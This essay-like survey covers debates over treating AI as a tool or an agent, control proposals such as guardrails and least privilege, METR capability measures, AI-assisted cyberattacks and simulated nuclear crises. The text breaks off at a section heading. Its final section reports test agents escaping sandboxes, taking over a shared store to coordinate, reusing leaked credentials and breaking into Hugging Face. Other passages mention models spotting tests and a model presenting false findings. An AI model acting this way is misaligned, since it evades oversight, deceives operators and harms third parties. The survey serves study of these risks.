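If people can limit an AI's power, they don't have to ensure it shares their values. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI, as one extreme and human approval of every action as the other. They expect a person who must approve everything to start approving actions without checking them or to lose business to a less careful rival, which is close to Gwern's argument that tools become agents. They prefer methods from other branches of engineering. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set limit, and the rule of "least privilege" gives a program only the access it needs. Designers can make actions reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. For example, an AI that moves a company's records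 could work on a copy and have no permission to delete the original. The guide concludes that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It argues that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

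This reasoning applies to clumsy systems, but a system that can detect a test could behave well until it is given control of the factory. The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reported that some models had begun to generate comments that a situation looked like a test (Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*). Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such behaviour but regard deception as an engineering problem, one where developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals.

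Toner thinks the tool view is a reasonable starting point, because it fits most technologies and fitted nearly all AI when she spoke. But she expects companies to earn more from systems that take on long, open-ended tasks with little review, and she doubts it will be useful to call those systems tools. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect the market to favor well-controlled AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise's owner decided to shut Cruise down.

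They also give social media as a counterexample. Its companies prospered while arguably neglecting safety, and nobody could easily prove that a particular feed had harmed a particular person. The market rewards control when customers can see a failure and trace it to the product. They can do that with a crashed car and probably with a deleted database, but they may not be able to when an agent quietly damages a stranger's network.

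Narayanan and Kapoor allow for the possibility that they are wrong by sorting their resilience measures by whether they would help or hurt if AI did become uncontrollable. Incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protections would help either way. Open models and more competition would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to contain, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as an example of what can happen when everyone depends on the same software.

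### What the economy showed by 2026

In the spring of 2026, the American economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, although he thinks AI is much more dangerous than they do. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures are a rough test, because an economy can grow at its usual rate while AI changes some jobs a great deal.

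Surveys of who uses AI can overstate how much people rely on it. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used it, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Those figures predate today's much more capable models, and doctors may have adopted AI faster since.

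Even heavy use of AI may do little to speed up a whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up work that earlier technology had already made efficient, while the real delays come from regulation and other outside constraints. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of making a new program, and AI makes that part three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the developers can release only 29 percent more programs in the same time, because deciding what to build and testing it take as long as before. In fields such as law, Narayanan and Kapoor add, competition can cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents, neither gains an advantage and the dispute may cost as much as before.

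Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow gains of this kind, but Aschenbrenner would predict roughly the same at this stage, because his argument depends on the automation of AI research, which doesn't require insurance companies or farms to change first. The economy's record so far therefore doesn't show which of the longer-term forecasts is right.

### Why slow adoption doesn't limit the worst harm

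A national productivity figure adds up the results of millions of firms, so no single firm affects it much. The worst harm, however, depends on the most capable attacker and the least protected target. If 10,000 criminals want to break into hospitals and only one in 1,000 learns to use AI well, no economic survey would detect that rate of adoption. There would still be ten capable attackers, each able to run the same program against hundreds of hospitals.

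Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson expected AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields and thought the government might have to keep some products off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse rested on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. It had never rested on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They conceded that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were at real risk. They also accepted that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help briefly, and that testing before release could give defenders a chance to prepare.

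They still preferred resilience. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and occasional military force, and the limits could be enforced only because bombs need enriched uranium. They believed that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that the public can get nearly the same capabilities within months. To prevent that spread, a government would have to license models and restrict what researchers publish, and then perhaps do the same for the next powerful technology.

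But a delay of a few months can matter. Suppose a hospital takes four months to install a repair. Attackers who get the model on the day the hospital learns of the flaw have four months to exploit it, while those who get it three months later have one. Kapoor and Narayanan would use the delay to give defenders time to install repairs, so their dispute with Thompson is over how much control a government should take to get that delay.

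Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. Such programs have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. A fuzzer, one common type, feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and a skilled person must then work out how to turn the crash into an attack. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because an AI agent may be able to do the skilled person's work too. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that when computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

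They acknowledge that the plan has a political weakness. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, none of which the US federal government is known for handling well. An executive order aimed at a few companies would be much easier to issue.

### Agents in the authors' later writing

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. A year later, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had not released the code or logs or reported checking whether the agents copied an existing system. But the five accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work nearly alone on some tasks for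 very long periods without getting stuck.

They have kept the framework. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that it was correct and useful unless there was a discontinuity. In his post about the talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he names AI that repeatedly improves itself as a possible cause. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. This exception is large, because Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expect that kind of discontinuity.

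At the start of September, *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, included one from August arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That essay gives Narayanan's confidence some support, though its evidence came from only two case studies. No essay on the list was devoted to that summer's agent incidents. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, applied the tool view to the best known of them, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering and says that talk of autonomous machines lets it avoid responsibility. Her case about who is responsible is strong, but poor containment explains only why the agents could get out, not why they tried. The escape also counts against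 the guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, since it happened during a test.

### Harari, Margaryan and the meaning of "agent"

Khlaaf's refusal to attribute intentions to software has a more philosophical version. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, by contrast, said on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent rather than a tool. He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it might take power away from people.

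Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, answered him in *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan reserves the word "agent" for a being that acts with forethought and intention, and that regulates and reflects on its own conduct. By this definition, current machines are not agents. Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, arguing that collaboration requires partners of similar status who can intend things and bear responsibility.

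Harari exaggerates the novelty, since trading programs were making decisions by themselves long before chatbots. But he and Margaryan also mean different things by "agent". Under Bengio's definition, a system only has to observe its surroundings and act in them to achieve goals to count as an agent. An AI that breaks into a network causes the same problem for the network's owner whether or not it can reflect. Margaryan's stricter definition is useful in court, where it keeps a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the software will do.

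Margaryan also argues that AI should remain firmly under human control and warns people against depending on it too much. Bengio would agree with the goal, but he doubts that the systems companies now build will allow it.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Scientist AI would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would give estimates of their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues want to remove lasting goals and the means to act on the world, the features that make a system an agent.

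A Scientist AI would be trained differently from a chatbot. A language model learns by predicting what people would write, so it comes to imitate people, including those who lie or scheme. Developers then reward the answers they like, which can teach it to please them rather than tell the truth. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence as an observation to explain. If 1,000 reviews praise a drug, the drug may work or the manufacturer may have paid for the reviews, and the system would have to consider both explanations.

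It would weigh these theories with Bayes' rule. The probability of a theory T, given data D, is proportional to how well T predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Simpler theories start with a higher P(T). To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities:

P(answer | question, D) = sum over T of P(answer | question, T) × P(T | D)

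No computer can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation, for instance by sampling theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. The training would score the networks only on how closely they match the correct probabilities, not on what happens after somebody reads an answer. An answer would then not score higher for changing the reader's behaviour. This is meant to prevent self-fulfilling answers like the one in Yudkowsky's story of the patient.

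Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because there is only one correct set of probabilities and the extra power brings the system closer to it. An agent trained on rewards may instead find better ways to cheat. The argument is sound for a perfect calculation, but any real network will make errors. Their case depends on those errors being harmless, which nobody can be sure of in advance.

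The same system could act as a guardrail for agents that other companies build, blocking any proposed action whose estimated chance of harm exceeded a limit. Averaging over theories would help it catch dangers that are unlikely but serious. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and an agent proposes to run an unfamiliar program. There is a 90 percent chance that the program is an ordinary update, with a 0.1 percent risk of harm, and a 10 percent chance that it is an attack in disguise, with a 40 percent risk. A checker that considered only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and let the program run. The average, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 4.1 percent, so the system would block the program.

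A limit on each action isn't enough for a long task. If an agent takes 500 actions and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing harm, each passes a 1 percent limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 92 percent. The guardrail would also have to assess the whole plan, which is harder, and somebody would have to define harm precisely enough for the guardrail to calculate its probability.

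Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

### Aguirre's and Tegmark's proposals

Bengio offers companies a design, but Aguirre and Tegmark also want governments to stop companies from building the alternative. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be very useful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its field but has little autonomy or generality.

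Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing used to train a model at 10^27 operations, and the computing used to run it at 10^20 operations a second. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and executives could be personally liable. Narrow, weak or passive systems would get lighter treatment, which would give companies a financial reason to build them. This liability might change the calculation behind Gwern's prediction, because the seller of an agent would pay for the harm it did to strangers. The caps are less durable, because a fixed cap on training permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

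Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, Tallinn and others, defines tool AI more loosely, as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. By that definition, a self-driving car can be a tool even though it acts without asking. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, and that a race to AGI would have no winner because nobody knows how to control AGI. He wants safety standards like those for drugs. Companies would have to show that a system is controllable before selling it.

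| | What makes a system a tool | Who would enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | It has no goals of its own and takes no actions | The developer, by controlling training and access | A user can turn its answers into actions |
| Aguirre | It lacks high autonomy, high generality or high intelligence | Governments and courts, through caps and liability | Computing power is a poor measure of all three |
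| Tegmark | People can control it, even if it acts | A regulator that approves systems before sale | Experts don't agree on what would prove control |

### Turning a tool back into an agent

Tallinn's old objection, that anyone could add a loop to carry out a tool's answers, applies fully to Scientist AI. This can be dangerous even if the model has no goals. If somebody asks how to maximise a company's profits over ten years, an accurate answer might include making sure that nobody can switch the program off.

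Bengio and colleagues can reply that the user could also ask the model what the plan would lead to, and that the model would have no motive to lie. This is an improvement on the tools Armstrong worried about, whose reassuring summaries might hide a disaster. It protects a careful user, but it doesn't stop a careless user who never asks or a terrorist who wants the harm the model predicts.

If a Scientist AI runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can put every request through the guardrail and refuse to answer those that look like steps in a harmful plan. But an attacker could split the plan into questions that look innocent, like the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor think no model can recognise. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, users can remove the guardrail, so a Scientist AI would need the same protection against theft that Hendrycks and colleagues want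 for other powerful models.

Aguirre answers that whoever adds the loop has built an autonomous system and should be legally liable for it. Liability would deter a bank or a software company, though not a criminal gang. Deterring law-abiding companies still matters a good deal, because they own most of the computers that could run large numbers of agents.

Most customers will still prefer an assistant that does the work to one that only gives advice. The guardrail addresses this problem better than the rest of Bengio's proposal, since people could keep using agents. A company could sell an agent that sends only its irreversible actions for checking, and accept a short delay on those. The company would have a stronger reason to do so if its insurer or a court expected the check.

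## 2025 and 2026: what AI systems could do alone and against computer networks

The urgency of keeping AI a tool depends partly on how much an agent can do without help. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed rating each model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

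### How METR computes a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. It then connects a model to software tools and lets it try each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve has this form:

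p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, first scored 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives about seven seconds. METR publishes no 99 percent figures because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

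A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
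|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too wide to be useful |

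The first four rows use METR's figures from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least four times in less than 14 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

METR can locate a model's limit only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. David Rein of METR called the estimate "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure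 horizons above 16 hours. The model's true horizon could be much longer.

The trend is clear despite the noise. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it fits the earlier figures. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings,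 or just under five months at that rate, and GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview.

The models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But even there, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

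### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics say the time horizon exaggerates what AI can do in a workplace. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR compares models with a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard. A program can score every task, no task involves another person or agent, and few have a penalty for mistakes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the main fault is the 50 percent standard, because current AI lacks reliability more than anything else.

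Figures from inside AI companies support the critics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from the benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

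The critics are right about the level of performance, but performance inside OpenAI is also improving quickly. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 percent in March. Naam replies that the length of real-world tasks agents can complete is growing far more slowly than the benchmark predicts, and that the gap is widening.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In September Anthropic had said AI hadn't yet produced a sustained doubling of its progress. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which mostly assisted researchers and seldom worked entirely alone. Outsiders can't check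 this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

A model can have a long time horizon without having agency. People supply every task in METR's collection, and a model with a week-long horizon still needs somebody to assign it a task. But a longer horizon lets a model take more steps between human decisions, which gives it more time to do something nobody asked for.

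Attacks on computers suit these models better than most office work does. A program can check whether an attack has succeeded, which gives developers a clear result to train models on. A criminal can also often try again after a failure, whereas an employer needs work that is right nearly every time. If a model succeeds in half its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.5^5). Marcus's objection is therefore weaker for crime than for employment, unless a failed attempt alerts the victim.

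### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September and closed the accounts. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got into only a few of their targets.

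Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company published none of the technical traces that other defenders normally use to confirm an attack and look for it on their own networks. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why a model that so often refused or misled ordinary users would work so well for these attackers. Others pointed out that the hackers relied on widely available tools, and that a company selling AI benefits from a story about how powerful its AI is.

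Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. People had to check its results, which slowed the operation down.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent describes how much of the work the AI carried out, and most of the work in a break-in is repetitive. If a person makes five decisions and a program carries out 5,000 actions, the program has done 99.9 percent of the work by count, but the person still directs the operation. The campaign is much stronger evidence for the weapon view than for the agent view, since people chose the victims and wanted the result. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the practical change was that a few people could run operations against many targets at once.

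### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Controlled tests don't rely on a company's account of what happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's computer network, to measure attack skills. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey to full control, and the Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

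In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The Institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent, and with 6 in 10, from 26 to 88 percent. In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step also produce large gains in overall success. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30 percent of the time would require a 96.3 percent success rate at each step, and finishing 60 percent of the time would require 98.4 percent.

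No defenders monitored the range, it lacked much of the security software that companies normally run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The Institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The Institute therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Defenders could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker never fails at a step, but each of the 32 steps has a 10 percent chance of alerting somebody who then shuts the attacker out, only 3 percent of attacks would reach the end (0.9^32). If the chance of an alert at each step is 2 percent, 52 percent would. The same AI model could be a minor threat to a bank with a good security team and a serious one to a small water company that has nobody watching at night. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about neglected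 infrastructure and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to spend money on defence.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to do this, and that the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. A company that withholds such a model therefore also withholds a better assistant for ordinary programmers.

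Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to the model, gave the clearest evidence of the benefit. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox, compared with 22 security fixes from an earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, and it argued that defenders could now hope to find nearly all of them. That would favour defenders in the long run, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and each needs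 fixing only once. However, new code adds new flaws, and the benefit may be smaller for software that can't be updated within days, as Firefox can.

Most software takes longer to repair. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed less than 1 percent of the flaws it had found. If a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and volunteers can repair 100, the list of unrepaired flaws grows by 900 a month, and anyone who steals the list or finds the same flaws can use them in attacks. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once developers have repaired it and customers have installed the repair.

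The security company AISLE questioned whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. It gave small, cheap models the sections of code in which Mythos Preview had found some of its best-known flaws. All eight models recognised a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and one of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE concluded that the system around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, mattered more than the model. AISLE sells such systems, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

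The experiment shows that smaller models can recognise a flaw when given the right piece of code, but Mythos Preview had to find that piece in a large program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 sections has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but wrongly reports 5 percent of the sound sections will produce about 500 false alarms along with one correct report. AISLE's result didn't show that small models could match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, but it still weakens the case for relying on secrecy, since a patient attacker could combine a small model with a good way of checking its reports.

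### The encryption scare of November 2026

Rumours about cryptography showed how easily people can overestimate what an AI system can do. Much of the internet uses RSA encryption, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements, including ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which creates digital signatures. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

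NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that researchers heard about a new result after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November. On 29 November an Anthropic researcher posted a link to a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose website promised a statement. Elon Musk repeated a rumour that AI had broken RSA, according to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, and people began to fear for banks and cryptocurrencies.

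Anthropic released four papers the next day. An unreleased version of Claude had found a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically faster" than any earlier method, which means faster once the problem is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^(1000 + n/8). At a size of 1,000, the old attack takes 2^250 steps and the new one takes 2^1125, so the new attack is impractical. It is faster only above a size of 8,000, where both attacks take more than 2^2000 steps.

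The real result was similar. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the review group as 21 independent cryptographers. The group calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the weakest settings of the new standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The group called the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that are better in theory but need far too much computation to run. It found no new way for ordinary computers to break lattice cryptography, and the other three papers supported the security of some lattice methods.

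No agency treated the result as an emergency. The review group advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because delay would leave them relying on older methods that quantum computers could break much more easily. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed. According to ACS, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems that week to adopt post-quantum standards "immediately". This suggests that the agency did not believe AI had broken those standards.

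The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". The criticism is fair, since one sentence saying that current systems were safe would have prevented most of the alarm. Anthropic had reason to let specialists check the work first, but it could still have said in the meantime whether bank accounts were at risk.

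The finding still matters as evidence of what AI can discover. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) reported that Kobeissi called it a "deeply remarkable cryptographic result" and thought it came entirely from prompting Claude. Human mathematicians had not yet checked the proofs. A computer program had verified the reasoning, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with what the papers claimed. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices both standards use, and the review group expected researchers to improve the attack. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worried that technology would eventually be able to exploit the weakness.

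A smaller result that July had a more direct effect. Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, and ACS reports that NIST dropped HAWK from consideration. HAWK wasn't yet a standard, so nobody had to replace a working system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that, for existing systems, the review group advises combining methods based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

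### Simulated nuclear crises

Military planners also want to know what AI systems would recommend in a crisis. In a paper published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reported on 21 games in which three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so a model could bluff.

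In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or conceded most of what its opponent wanted. The models' behavior also depended on the rules. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

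Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and they weren't independent because the same models played repeatedly under similar rules. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, as human players sometimes do, and Payne didn't have human leaders play the same games for comparison. Under his rules, an accident could also make an action more severe than the one a model chose, which escalated some crises. The results therefore can't show how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

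Human control of the launch decision may not be enough. A model that only advises is a tool in the sense that it cannot fire a weapon, but because of automation bias, a leader with ten minutes to decide could accept its advice without examining it.

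## 2026: AI agents that acted outside their instructions

In most of the tests and attacks of 2025 and early 2026, a person had told the AI what to attack. In July 2026, hundreds of agents in a test at OpenAI broke into a company that nobody had told them to target. Out-of-scope actions, meaning those not authorised as part of an agent's task, became the main evidence for the agent view that summer. Supporters of the tool view could reasonably reply that people had also set up the test badly in most of the known incidents.

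### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Each task gave an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Its instructions said that any other method would fail. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open access to the internet.

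According to a technical report by OpenAI, the trouble began two months earlier, during training. An agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and began using the store to exchange messages. In late June, agents took control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI's staff then discovered the intrusion, took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July.

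By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up new boards. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated what happened on the main one. They counted roughly 1,200 agents there, which had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

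On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and posted them for the others. The next day the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to exploit it. About 700 took part in the attack. Agents had administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after an agent first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

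The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were only a few percent of those OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. But of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Messages from other agents may have led them to join, although agents that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part.

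Many of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

### What the agents were trying to do

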